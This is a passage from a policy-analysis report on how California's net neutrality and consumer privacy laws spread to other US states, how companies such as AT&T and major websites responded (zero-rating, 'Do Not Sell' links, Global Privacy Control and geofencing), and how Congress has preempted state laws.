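By October 2019, 39 states had taken some action on net neutrality, according to MultiState (2019), which tracks state legislation. Most of this action went no further than bills and resolutions. Eleven states ended up with a law, an executive order on state contracts, or both.

| Measure | States | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
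| Law restoring all the FCC's 2015 protections | California | Every provider serving customers in the state |
| Law restoring some of them | Colorado, Maine, Oregon, Vermont, Washington | Varies: Washington covers all providers, Maine and Oregon those with public contracts |
| Executive order | Hawaii, Montana, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island, Vermont | Companies that want state contracts |

The list of executive orders comes from NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, and the list of six states with laws comes from van Schewick's 2024 filing. Other counts differ slightly. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) includes resolutions and counts seven states, adding New Jersey. These executive orders are weaker than laws because a provider can avoid them by giving up the state's business, and a later governor can withdraw them.

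Few of these laws followed California's lead. Washington enacted the first in March 2018, when Oregon's legislature had already passed its own bill (Fortune, 2018). Only Colorado and Maine legislated after California, in 2019. The states all had the FCC's 2015 rules as a model, and van Schewick (2020), in *California Defends its Net Neutrality Law*, noted that no state except California had restored all of them. Her list of states with laws did not grow between late 2019 and March 2024, although nine more states introduced bills in 2021.

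Litigation may be one reason other states stopped copying California's law so soon. A state that passed its own version in 2019 or 2020 could expect a similar lawsuit, and California was not yet enforcing SB 822. By the time the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2022, a Democrat was in the White House and supporters of net neutrality could hope for a national rule. Lyons (2024), in *Net Neutrality and the Future of State Broadband Regulation*, describes the revival of state broadband regulation as "a vector for opposition to the Trump administration". That is a critic's view, but it fits the timing of the bills. Legislators also had few flagrant abuses to point to. And after AT&T stopped zero-rating everywhere, people in other states had that benefit of California's law without passing one.

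Since November 2025, federal grant terms have given states another reason not to pass net neutrality laws. The terms limit state control of prices and require any state that takes the federal broadband money to stop enforcing net neutrality rules against the providers it funds. Dayen (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that this applies to future laws too. In November 2026, California became the last state to accept the money. A state that copied SB 822 now could not enforce it against many of the largest companies without breaking those terms.

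### AT&T's withdrawal from New York

Providers reacted differently to New York's price cap for low-income households than to California's law. New York began enforcing the cap on January 15, 2025, and AT&T stopped offering Internet Air, its home internet service over the 5G mobile network, in the state that day. AT&T (2025) told existing customers that their service would end on March 1 and that the last 45 days would be free. AT&T had no wired home network in New York, so it was in effect leaving the state's home broadband market.

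The company kept selling Internet Air in 47 other states and the District of Columbia, according to the New York State Telecommunications Association's *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (2025). The industry filed the brief two days after the withdrawal to support its claim that the law would drive providers away. The Supreme Court had already declined the case and did not reconsider.

AT&T had little to lose by leaving, since its fixed wireless service was available to only about 2 percent of New Yorkers, according to Community Networks' *States Should Consider Adopting Their Own Affordable Broadband Law*. Verizon and Charter have far bigger networks in the state, and the state's utility regulator said in 2024 that both already offered low-income plans that met the law's terms or came close. AT&T returned in 2026 with the price cap still in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T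 Fixed Wireless Back in New York* (July 2026). The threat of exit was therefore weaker than the industry had told the Supreme Court.

The withdrawal also makes AT&T's 2021 argument harder to believe. A company that sells a wireless service in 47 states but not in New York can treat customers differently by state, though a home service with a fixed address is easier to separate than a phone plan. Prices are even easier to vary by state. A provider can charge $20 in New York and its usual rate in New Jersey, so it has no need to apply the cap nationally. No other state has passed such a law. California legislators dropped a similar bill in 2025 after the federal agency running the broadband programme told them that any provider winning a grant would have to be exempt throughout the state.

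### What else might explain providers' restraint

Opponents of regulation have long held that providers would behave well without net neutrality laws. Szóka and Dunstan (2023), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, credit consumer demand, providers' promises to their customers, and the consumer protection laws that enforce those promises. This explains well why a provider would not block a popular website, since customers would notice at once. It works less well where customers cannot see who is at fault. Van Schewick's 2024 filing describes how, from at least 2013 to 2015, providers serving more than 75 percent of American broadband customers let their connections to other networks become congested in order to extract fees. Netflix paid, but for companies that refused, the congestion ended only when the FCC's 2015 rules took effect. Consumer demand also does not explain why AT&T gave up a free service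 that its customers liked.

Fear of new federal rules could explain why AT&T went further than California required. In March 2021 the party that had written the 2015 rules was back in power, and the FCC had already criticised Data Free TV. But while the 2015 rules were in force, AT&T launched the programme and carriers throttled video. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 decision removed most of the federal threat. If sponsored data returns in states without a net neutrality law, fear of the FCC probably mattered more than this record suggests.

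The spread of unlimited plans is probably a bigger part of the answer. Zero-rating benefits only customers with a data cap, so AT&T customers on unlimited plans lost nothing when the programme ended, as the Inquirer noted in *AT&T halting some free data services in response to California law*. AT&T did not say in its statement how many customers still had capped plans. If there were few, it had little revenue to protect in other states, and even a small saving from running one system would have been enough to favour a single national rule under the splitting condition.

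State law is still the best explanation for the timing. AT&T kept Data Free TV going for four years after federal regulators dropped their objections, then announced its end about a month after a judge let California enforce a ban. The law probably forced AT&T to end the program in California, and AT&T ended it everywhere else because complying nationwide cost little and gave it a chance to lobby Congress. The result is a fragile de facto national standard that covers one practice by one company.

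The federal grant terms may now provide a test of this explanation. Under Condition 50, California would stop enforcing its net neutrality law for 14 years against any provider that receives the broadband money. Van Schewick points out that the clause covers everything such a provider sells in the state, including mobile service. AT&T is due to receive $331 million, and Verizon and Frontier, which Verizon bought, are due to receive $173 million combined. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accepted the $1.4 billion while challenging the conditions. The state says it still wants to enforce the law, but a letter from its utility regulator did not change the federal agency's position, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Condition 50 holds, the two carriers that stopped zero-rating in 2021 will be free to start again in California. If they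 do, the state law had restrained them there; otherwise, the growth of unlimited plans becomes the more likely reason they stopped.

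## How did California's privacy law spread, and what changed on the way?

Only five states besides California restored any of the old net neutrality rules by statute. Far more states followed California in passing privacy laws, but most based theirs on a Virginia law whose first draft came from an Amazon lobbyist. In several respects, that model protects people less than California's law does.

### A law passed to avoid a ballot measure

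California lets citizens put a proposed statute to the voters if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, chose this route to keep his privacy proposal away from lobbyists in the legislature. He and a few allies wrote a measure and collected some 629,000 signatures for it (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, 2021). The campaign benefited from the news in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had misused the personal data of tens of millions of people.

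Legislators feared the ballot measure because it would have been hard to amend. An amendment would have needed 70 percent of each house and the governor's signature, and it would have had to further the measure's aims. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a reasonable privacy bill by June 28, 2018, the last day he could withdraw it. The legislature met the deadline by passing the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

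The CCPA took effect in January 2020. Californians can ask a business what personal information it holds about them, have it deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. The business may not penalise them for asking, and if it sells data it must post a link reading "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The 2018 text covered companies that had more than $25 million in yearly revenue, handled data on at least 50,000 "consumers, households, or devices", or earned at least half their revenue from selling personal data.

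Because the CCPA was an ordinary statute, a later legislature could have weakened it by a simple majority. Mactaggart took a new measure to the voters, who approved the California Privacy Rights Act, or Proposition 24, in November 2020. Most of it took effect in January 2023. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules and brings cases, and it let people limit how businesses use sensitive data such as health details or precise location. It also required businesses to collect no more data than they reasonably need and removed their guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Mary Stone Ross, who had helped write the 2018 measure, opposed Proposition 24 because she thought it weakened the law's core definitions.

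Proposition 24 also made the law harder for the legislature to weaken. In California, legislators cannot amend a statute that voters enacted unless the statute allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments by a simple majority, but only if they further its purpose of protecting privacy, so a court could strike down an amendment that weakened the law. Another ballot measure or an act of Congress could still weaken it.

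### The breach notification precedent

The CCPA's backers expected other states to copy it, as they had copied California's car emission standards. A closer precedent was California's data breach law, which since 2003 has required companies to tell Californians when a breach may have exposed their personal information. ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Atlanta, had a 2004 breach that affected nearly 145,000 people. It first notified only 35,000 people, all Californians, because no other state required notice. After an outcry, it notified the rest.

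People elsewhere learned from the episode that companies could legally hide breaches from them. At least 36 states had notification laws by 2007, and Alabama became the last of the fifty to pass one in 2018. Some of these laws widened California's definition of personal information, while others let a company stay silent if it reasonably judged that harm was unlikely. Congress has never passed a general breach notification law, although federal rules cover industries such as health care and banking.

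Breach notification laws were easier for other states to copy than the CCPA because they impose one duty, after an event that companies already want to avoid. The CCPA's right to stop the sale of data reduces the revenue of any company that depends on advertising or data sales, so industry had much more reason to fight over the wording.

### From California's text to Virginia's

At first, other states borrowed from California's text. At least seventeen considered comprehensive privacy bills in 2018 and 2019, and Chander and colleagues describe bills in ten states that largely copied the CCPA or offered similar rights. A Connecticut bill included the same requirement for a toll-free number. In Massachusetts, the core definition of personal information differed from California's by one word. A North Dakota legislator was prompted by a television programme about European privacy law, but his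 bill took its definition of a covered business almost word for word from California.

None of these ten bills became a comprehensive law. Connecticut, North Dakota and Texas ordered studies instead. Nevada passed a law letting people stop websites from selling their data, but it covered fewer businesses than California's and gave people no right to see their data or delete it.

Virginia became the second state with a comprehensive privacy law in 2021. Its chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft (Feathers and Ng, 2022, *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*). Marsden defended this by saying that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything" and that consumer groups had been asleep. The groups replied that they could not match the industry's staff in dozens of states at once.

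According to CPO Magazine, the draft incorporated parts of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Microsoft supported and that failed repeatedly in Washington State, where consumer groups thought it too weak. That bill borrowed the idea of a written risk assessment from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It also used the GDPR's terms "controller", for the company that decides how data is used, and "processor", for a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Microsoft had already extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide, so a similar law would have cost it little and might have cost smaller rivals more.

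Trade groups then recommended Virginia's law to other legislatures. Feathers and Ng found that TechNet, an association of technology companies, had given evidence on privacy bills in at least ten states since 2021. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, another industry group, asked Hawaii's legislators to reject a bill because it differed too much from Virginia's law. By April 2021, 14 states had bills based on the same framework or weaker ones, according to The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*.

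### How many states have a law

Colorado passed a privacy law a few months after Virginia. Connecticut and Utah followed in 2022, seven states in 2023 and seven more in 2024. No state passed one in 2025. Four did between March and June 2026, bringing the total to 23 by CCIA's count.

Other tallies differ mainly because of Florida, whose 2023 law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, leaves Florida out for that reason in *The State of Privacy*, its June 2026 comparison of 21 laws. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counted 24 that month, and the advertising trade body 4As counts 25 "frameworks".

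Not all of the enacted laws are in force yet. Of the four 2026 statutes, Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's in May 2027, and Vermont's in January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). At the end of 2026, residents of 19 states can use the rights these laws grant, or 20 with Florida.

### Three models compared

Most of the laws resemble Virginia's. Maryland, which legislated in 2024, went further than either Virginia or California on what companies may collect.

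| | California | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Revenue above $26.6 million, or large-scale handling or sale of data | Data on 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if data sales bring in over half of revenue | Data on 35,000 residents, or fewer if data sales bring in much of the revenue |
| Ordinary data | Opt-out | Opt-out | Opt-out |
| Sensitive data | Right to limit its use | Opt-in | Collected only if strictly necessary; no sale |
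| Limit on collection | Proportionate to the purpose | Adequate for the disclosed purpose | Proportionate to what the consumer requested |
| Private right of action | Data breaches only | None | None |
| Rulemaking | Privacy agency | Attorney general, limited | None |
| Enforcer and top fine per violation | Agency and attorney general, $7,500 | Attorney general, $7,500 | Attorney general, $25,000 |
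| Time to fix a violation first | At the regulator's discretion | Guaranteed 30 days | At the attorney general's discretion |

An opt-out rule lets a company use data until the person objects, while an opt-in rule requires it to ask first. Most people never change a default, so an opt-in rule usually protects more of them. California is the least strict of the three on sensitive data, which Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope* calls a paradox. ITIF lists Maryland among the opt-in states, but Maryland's statute goes further and bans the sale of sensitive data even if the consumer agrees.

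Data minimisation, the duty to collect no more data than necessary, depends on who defines what is necessary. Suppose a company that makes a recipe app wants to collect a list of the other apps on a user's phone to build advertising profiles. In Virginia, it can do so if it discloses advertising as a purpose and the user doesn't opt out. In Maryland, it probably can't collect the list at all, because the user asked only for recipes. In California, it would have to show that the collection was proportionate to a purpose users could expect.

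California's law has the widest scope. It covers employees, job applicants and business contacts, whom most other states exclude, and its revenue test applies to large companies even if they hold little consumer data. It also counts a transfer as a sale if the company receives anything of value, while Virginia counts only transfers for money. A shop that lets an advertising company track its visitors in exchange for free analytics is probably selling data under California's law but not under Virginia's.

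Enforcement depends almost everywhere on a state attorney general. Even in California, individuals can sue only over a data breach caused by poor security, for $100 to $750 each or their actual losses. Under Virginia's privacy law, a person whose data a company sells after they opt out cannot sue the company.

### Did California, Europe or the industry shape the laws?

Chander and colleagues argue that California, more than Europe, prompted the American state privacy laws. Timing is a large part of their case. The EU adopted a general data protection law in 1995, but no American state followed for more than twenty years. Within a year of the CCPA, legislatures across the country were considering similar bills, often using California's wording.

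They suggest several reasons legislators would prefer California's law to the GDPR as a model. The state had led on privacy before, and its law was already a compromise reached in the home of Silicon Valley. Companies that had to obey the CCPA anyway might not oppose a copy of it. The CCPA was also a short American statute that a legislature could copy into its own code, whereas the GDPR has 99 articles and 173 explanatory recitals and assumes a European legal system.

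Chander and colleagues drew their evidence on wording from bills, but most of the statutes that states later enacted took their structure from Virginia's law, including the European vocabulary that Virginia had inherited from the Washington bill. The article had treated the Washington bill as an exception, explained by Microsoft's influence in its home state. It was right that California's example would prompt other states to legislate, but wrong about whose text they would follow.

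Utah shows how the law could both spread and change. In late 2019 a lawyer for technology companies in California called Kirk Cullimore, a Utah state senator, and said his clients found the new California law burdensome. He suggested that Utah pass a business-friendly law before anyone proposed a stricter one, and sent draft language, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. Utah enacted a version in 2022. California's law prompted Utah's, but mostly as an example that Utah's drafters wanted to avoid.

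The evidence that industry wrote the laws is strongest for Virginia and Utah, whose sponsors have described how the bills began. For other states, the evidence is mostly of lobbying effort. Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms for large technology companies and their associations in 31 states. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* showed from the company's internal documents that Amazon had killed or undermined protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, puts 17 states in its "industry-drafted" category. That label goes too far if it means that companies wrote each law, since a legislature can copy Virginia's text for its own reasons, such as convenience.

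A better test is to compare what the companies wanted with what they got. According to Feathers and Ng, they wanted no private lawsuits, a narrow definition of "sale", and opt-outs that people must make on each website instead of once for all of them. They won almost completely on lawsuits, since no state on ITIF's list except California allows any. On the meaning of "sale" they won in Virginia, Indiana and Oklahoma, among others, but not everywhere. On opt-outs they lost in 12 of the 21 states that ITIF compared, where businesses must honour a universal opt-out such as Global Privacy Control. (Whether companies extend that choice to people in other states is a separate matter.)

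Industry drafts thus influenced who can enforce the laws more than what the laws require. It is harder to tell what would have happened without those drafts. Some states might have passed stronger laws, but all ten early bills modeled on California's law failed, which suggests that other states would have passed none. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an article in the *California Law Review*, attributes the similarity of more than fifty recent American proposals to the everyday practices of privacy law rather than to the GDPR or the CCPA. If lawyers and legislators already thought of privacy as individual rights plus internal compliance, they could have written similar bills without much copying.

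### Where the laws agree and differ

ITIF concludes that the state laws agree more than they differ. Nineteen of the 21 states it compares define personal data in nearly the same words. All 21 let people obtain and delete their data, 19 let them correct it, and 18 require consent before a company uses sensitive data. ITIF finds only two main disagreements. One is whether businesses must honour a universal opt-out. The other is whether businesses are guaranteed time to fix a violation before facing a penalty. Ten states guarantee it, and the other eleven allow it only if the attorney general agrees.

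ITIF wants Congress to preempt all the state laws with one national standard. That standard would leave out data minimisation, which every state on ITIF's list except Utah requires, and universal opt-outs, which a majority require. ITIF argues that both would deprive companies of useful data and reduce the advertising that pays for free services. The similarities ITIF found among the state laws weaken its claim that the patchwork is "unworkable in the long term", because a company that complies with one Virginia-style law has already done much of the work of complying with the next. Companies still have to check each state separately, because thresholds, exemptions and the meaning of "sale" vary.

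With the 2026 laws, the gap between state laws appears to be widening again, this time along party lines, as ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) argues. Alabama's law, which the legislature passed without a vote against it, exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees that do not sell personal data, and its definition of a sale excludes many transfers for analytics and marketing. Vermont's law applies to any business that offers the data of 3,000 residents for sale, and it adds neural data and reproductive health data to the sensitive category.

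Louisiana fits the pattern less well. Its law follows Virginia's on most points, but it covers any company that has revenue above $25 million, holds data on 75,000 "consumers, households, or devices", or gets half its revenue from selling data. This is the CCPA's 2018 test with a higher number of consumers. The match is too close to be accidental, although Louisiana may have taken the test from another state's bill. Louisiana also requires companies that sell sensitive data to post a warning, using the same wording as Texas.

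States have also tightened their existing laws. Five have ended the guaranteed period for fixing violations. Industry opposition weakened Connecticut's original bill, according to Issue One's *Data Privacy Report* (2023), but the state has since adopted stricter wording on data minimisation. In spring 2026 Virginia itself moved to ban the sale of precise location data, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026). In September Delaware barred companies from selling sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested, according to MediaPost.

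California, which started the state privacy movement, is now behind Maryland and Delaware on banning the sale of sensitive data. Its legislature passed a ban in 2026, but the governor vetoed it as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

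## Do companies give all Americans the privacy rights that some states require?

About 30 states have no comprehensive privacy law in force. Their residents can usually stop a website from selling their data only if the company voluntarily offers that choice. Many companies show everyone the "Do Not Sell" link that California requires, but it is much less clear that they act on opt-outs from people in other states. Many ignore opt-outs even from Californians.

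### What companies said

In November 2019, weeks before the CCPA took effect, Microsoft promised to extend the law's "core rights" to all its customers in the United States. The promise was easy to make because those customers already had the GDPR's main rights, and Microsoft expected many of them to find those controls stronger than California's.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group for online advertising, asked how common this was. In spring 2020 it met with about 80 senior privacy lawyers from publishers, brands and advertising technology companies, who then drafted a survey. IAB (2020) reported that about 60 percent of "businesses", the companies with the main duties under the CCPA, offered its rights to everyone, wherever they lived. Those that limited the opt-out to certain places typically looked up the visitor's IP address. The public summary does not give the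 number of companies that answered the survey. MediaPost's *Many Online Companies Extend CCPA Rights Nationwide, Survey Finds* treated the figure as 60 percent of the 80 lawyers, but 80 was the number who attended the meetings. Companies that volunteer for a trade group's compliance survey are also probably more careful than most.

Offering the rights to everyone cost these companies little. Most had received 100 or fewer requests to see data, and 100 or fewer to delete it. Among those with figures on opt-outs, most saw 1 to 5 percent of people opt out of data sales. In the invented example given earlier for the splitting condition, a company would extend the opt-out nationwide if 2 percent of people used it, but not if 5 percent did.

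A later survey, IAB's *State Privacy Law Survey Results* (2025), found that companies still leaned towards one approach for all states, but it had only 37 respondents. On advertising that uses minors' data, about twelve planned to apply the strictest state's age limit nationwide and three planned to go state by state. The split was closer on Maryland's ban on targeting advertising at minors, with about six respondents saying they would stop the practice everywhere and four only in Maryland.

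### Who sees the "Do Not Sell" link

Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, searched 497,870 English-language homepages in summer 2020 for a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link and found it on 9,838, or 2 percent. Most of the other sites were probably too small for the CCPA to cover. But even among the 9,998 sites that seemed to have enough Californian visitors to fall under the law, only 18 percent had the link.

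The researchers ran that first search from Boston, so they missed sites that showed the link only to Californians. In November and December 2020 they visited the homepages again, from Boston and California at the same time. They found the link on 12,222 sites and concluded that 2,101 of them, or 17 percent, hid it from people who seemed to be outside California. On 808 of these sites, the server sent the link to the visitor in California but not to the one in Boston. On the other 1,293, a script on the page seemed to control whether the link appeared. The researchers inferred this by comparing pages before and after their scripts ran, a less direct test. Even if all 2,101 sites did hide the link, more than four in five sites that had it also showed it to visitors outside California.

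They did so even though the law did not require it. The CCPA expressly lets a business keep a separate homepage for Californians if it takes reasonable steps to direct them there.

In *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues compared 1,016 popular websites across five states, checking each site twice a month from January to July 2023. They used a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, to appear to be in each state. California and Virginia had privacy laws in force throughout, Colorado's took effect in July, Utah's had not yet started, and Illinois had none.

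By the end, 581 sites had shown an opt-out link in at least one state, and 453 of them (78 percent) had shown it in all five, including Illinois. Most of the others showed it only in states with opt-out laws. Fifty-five showed it only in California and Virginia, 25 in those two states and Colorado, and nine only in California. The number of sites showing it in Colorado jumped as that state's law took effect.

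The wording suggests that California's law was the cause. California prescribes phrases such as "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information", while Virginia, Colorado and Utah let companies choose their own words. Most sites used California's phrases in the other states too.

However, a company that shows a privacy link to people in every state may still refuse some of their requests. When Tran and colleagues clicked Walmart's "Your Privacy Choices" link and gave Illinois as their state, the company replied that further requests were "not available in your state of residence". It added that it was advocating a national law, much as AT&T had done when it ended its free data programme. The researchers looked only for links and did not count how many other companies would refuse. They thought California's law might be working as a national one, and planned to test this by filing real opt-outs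 from Illinois.

Both sets of figures are out of date. Four states had comprehensive privacy laws in force in July 2023, and 19 do now, so a company saves less by hiding the link than it did then. But much of the dispute has moved from the link to Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal.

### How a website decides whose signal to honour

GPC replaces a click on every website with one setting. When the setting is on, the browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request it sends, and scripts on the page can read the same choice. DuckDuckGo's browser sends the signal automatically and Firefox has a setting for it, while Chrome users have to install an extension. The signal is not a request to delete data, and it does not stop a website from using data it has collected about its own visitors.

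The signal also doesn't include where the user lives. A company that wants to honour it only where the law requires, a practice called geofencing, has to guess the user's location. Most guess from the IP address, the number that tells a website where to send its reply. The site, or software it has bought, looks up the address in a commercial database that matches addresses to places. If the result is a state on the company's list, the software records an opt-out. Otherwise, it ignores the signal.

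A company that guesses a person's home state from their IP address can be wrong even when its location database is right. A student from Sacramento who attends college in Chicago is still legally a Californian, because state laws usually define residents by their permanent home, but her IP address is in Illinois. The same happens to business travelers and to soldiers stationed in other states. Some wireless carriers assign addresses from a pool that covers several states, so a phone in one state can appear to be in another. A VPN user appears to be wherever the VPN's server is.

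These errors probably fall most heavily on the people who send the signal. Senator Wyden (2026) made this point in an August letter urging ten state attorneys general and the chair of California's privacy agency to act against the practice. He argued that VPNs are popular with privacy-conscious people, who are also the most likely to turn on GPC. If so, a company that gets the location wrong for 3 percent of a state's residents could be ignoring a much larger share of the residents who have opted out.

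Those people may not notice. Since January 1, 2026, California has required websites to confirm that they have honoured an opt-out signal. Grigsby (2026) complained in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners do this confusingly. According to Wyden, businesses often show a badge when they honour the signal and nothing when they ignore it.

Wyden wrote that some of the largest American companies honour GPC for all visitors, but he did not name them or the companies that honour it only in certain locations. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), in a memo that Wyden attached to his letter, found no public information on which companies use location databases to limit GPC. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how common the practice is.

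Many websites buy their consent banners from specialist vendors, and Wyden's staff questioned several. Osano, Usercentrics and Transcend said they honour GPC from everyone. OneTrust, Ketch and TrustArc let customers limit it by location, and by default Ketch honours the signal only from states that require it. OneTrust's choices probably matter most. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) looked for four vendors' software on popular websites in 2025 and found OneTrust's on 17.8 percent of them, while none of the other three exceeded about 1 percent.

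Under pressure from Wyden, OneTrust said it would tell users when it rejects their GPC signal and ask those who seem to be out of state to confirm where they live. Ketch agreed to let users correct the location it has inferred, and TrustArc agreed to build a similar option for its clients. Because users only have to say where they live, someone from Illinois could claim to be Californian and get the same treatment. But users would have to answer on site after site, which GPC was meant to avoid.

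### Why California's rules favour honouring every signal

California's privacy regulations forbid businesses to make people verify their identity before opting out, although businesses may do so for requests to see, correct or delete data. When a company that geofences receives an opt-out signal from an Illinois address, the sender may be a travelling Californian, but the company cannot demand proof. Staff at California's privacy agency told Wyden's office that Californians keep their right to opt out through GPC wherever they are, so a company that ignores a Californian's signal may break the law. It can avoid this risk by honouring everyone's signal, which Wyden calls the most practical way to comply.

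This is a strong incentive, but not a clear legal requirement. InfoLawGroup's *Geofencers Beware*, a law firm's reading of the letter, notes that the agency's position is a staff statement, not formal guidance. Some privacy scholars call the position legally dubious and think it may conflict with constitutional limits on a state's power to regulate activity outside its borders. Their point is reasonable, since a company that followed the staff's view to be safe would also honour signals from people with no rights under California law.

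According to the firm, clients can honour the signal nationwide, which carries the least legal risk but shrinks the audience for targeted advertising. They can also keep the geofence, which preserves most of that audience, provided the site tells people that it has ignored their signal and lets them correct their state.

Other states give companies more room to geofence. The CRS counts at least 15 states whose laws let people use a universal opt-out such as GPC. Twelve of these laws are now in force, and the table shows how each deals with residence.

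| States | What the law or rules provide on residence |
|---|---|
| California | Nothing specific, but no identity checks for opt-outs |
| Minnesota | A company may rely on the IP address |
| Texas, Nebraska | A company may ignore a signal if it cannot establish residence with "commercially reasonable effort" |
| Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Montana, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon | The opt-out tool must let companies "accurately determine" residence |
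| Colorado | The tool need not prove residence, but must not prevent companies from checking it |

A company could argue that GPC fails the test in the seven states that require accuracy, because the signal carries no location. That argument would be risky in Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon, where officials list GPC as an example of a valid tool. In Texas and Nebraska, the outcome depends on what similar companies do. The CRS thought it was unclear whether a court would accept a location database as a reasonable effort. Wyden argues that the vendors' new prompts prove a better method exists.

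No regulator has yet brought a case about geofencing. California has reached settlements over ignored GPC signals with Sephora ($1.2 million in 2022), Healthline ($1.55 million in 2025) and Disney ($2.75 million in February 2026), but the CRS found that residence played no part in any of them. The cases against Sephora and Healthline seem to have rested on signals that the state's own investigators sent. An investigator in California would not notice a geofence, because the site would treat the visitor as a Californian. No state lets individuals sue over an ignored signal, so the student in Chicago cannot bring a case herself.

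### Whether websites act on the signal

A site without a geofence may still do nothing when it receives the signal. Researchers can test this because many websites record each visitor's choice in a short code that advertisers' scripts can read. The older version of the code has four characters, for example "1YYN". The 1 is a version number, the first Y means the site told visitors about their right to opt out, the second Y means this visitor has opted out, and the final N concerns an industry contract. If a site honours GPC, the third character should change from N to Y when the signal arrives.

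Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent the signal and checked records of this kind on about 11,000 sites, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation*. In April 2024 only 45 percent of websites respected the opt-out, according to Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don't Respect User Privacy*. The result depended heavily on which record the researchers read, since only 15 percent of sites using a newer code set it correctly. The method also shows only what a site recorded, which an advertiser may never read.

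The most recent numbers come from Aziz and Wilson, who visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian IP addresses between August and November 2025. With GPC switched on, 47 percent of sites recorded an opt-out in both the older code (610 of 1,310 sites) and the newer one (515 of 1,092). The newer code had improved a great deal since 2024, although the two studies looked at different sets of sites. Only about a fifth of the sites used either code, and the researchers could not run this test on the rest.

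They also checked whether the message reached the advertisers. Even before they opted out, 83 percent of the advertisers they observed never received either code. Whichever way they opted out, more than half of the sites then loaded less material from advertisers. But only 5 to 7 percent removed all their tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to another company, and 29 to 38 percent loaded at least as many as before. Some of this is legal, because a company may still send data to a contractor that promises not to use it for its own purposes. Outsiders cannot see those contracts. A few advertisers may also learn of the opt-out in some other format.

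The newer code has separate sections for individual states and one for the whole country. Aziz and Wilson found 490 sites that used only the national section, more than twice as many as the 232 that used only California's. Many companies apparently prefer to keep one record for all Americans. A single record makes it easy to give everyone the same choice, but it does not prove that companies do so.

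A 2026 audit by the company webXray was harsher. It found thousands of websites ignoring GPC and called this "industrial-scale noncompliance", according to PYMNTS. The company sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations (Pixel Envy, *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*), so it has an interest in finding many. Still, its result is consistent with the academic studies.

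### Which rights reached the other states

The link has come closest to a de facto national standard, because most sites that displayed it did so everywhere. Many large companies probably extended access and deletion rights nationwide too, since Europe already required them and few people used them. But the evidence for this is companies' own statements, and no one seems to have measured how they respond to requests from people in states without a privacy law.

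It is not clear that companies let all Americans stop the sale of their data. If fewer than half of testable sites record an opt-out signal from California, the share that would honour one from Illinois is probably even lower, because a site is unlikely to obey people who have no legal right to opt out while ignoring those who do. But a site that ignores a signal from Illinois may honour signals only from states that require it, or it may ignore them all. Aziz and Wilson tested only from California, so researchers would have to send the signal to the same sites from both states to tell which.

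The cost of honouring every signal may also be rising. The CRS cites an estimate that about 50 million people use a browser or extension that supports GPC, which it equates to 16 percent of American internet users. The true share is probably lower, since some of those people may live abroad or have left the setting off. But even 8 percent would exceed the 1 to 5 percent who opted out in 2020, and the more people opt out, the more a company can save by geofencing.

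Starting January 1, 2027, California will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal. Browser makers are unlikely to build a separate version for one state, so nearly all Americans will probably be able to send the signal, including those in states where no law requires companies to honor it.

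## When does Congress override state technology laws, and why not net neutrality or privacy?

Congress could settle the arguments over geofencing and opt-out signals by passing a single national privacy law. It has passed national laws on cars, email and food labels, each time after a state had legislated. It has considered many bills on net neutrality and privacy, but none has become law.

### Three state laws that Congress overrode

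California set the first American limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, carmakers asked for a national standard instead, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins.

Congress authorised federal emission rules in 1965 and barred states from setting their own in 1967. It exempted California, which could seek a federal waiver to keep stricter rules. Since 1977 other states have been free to adopt California's standards but not to write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards. Congress can also take the exemption back. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers, and the state sued.

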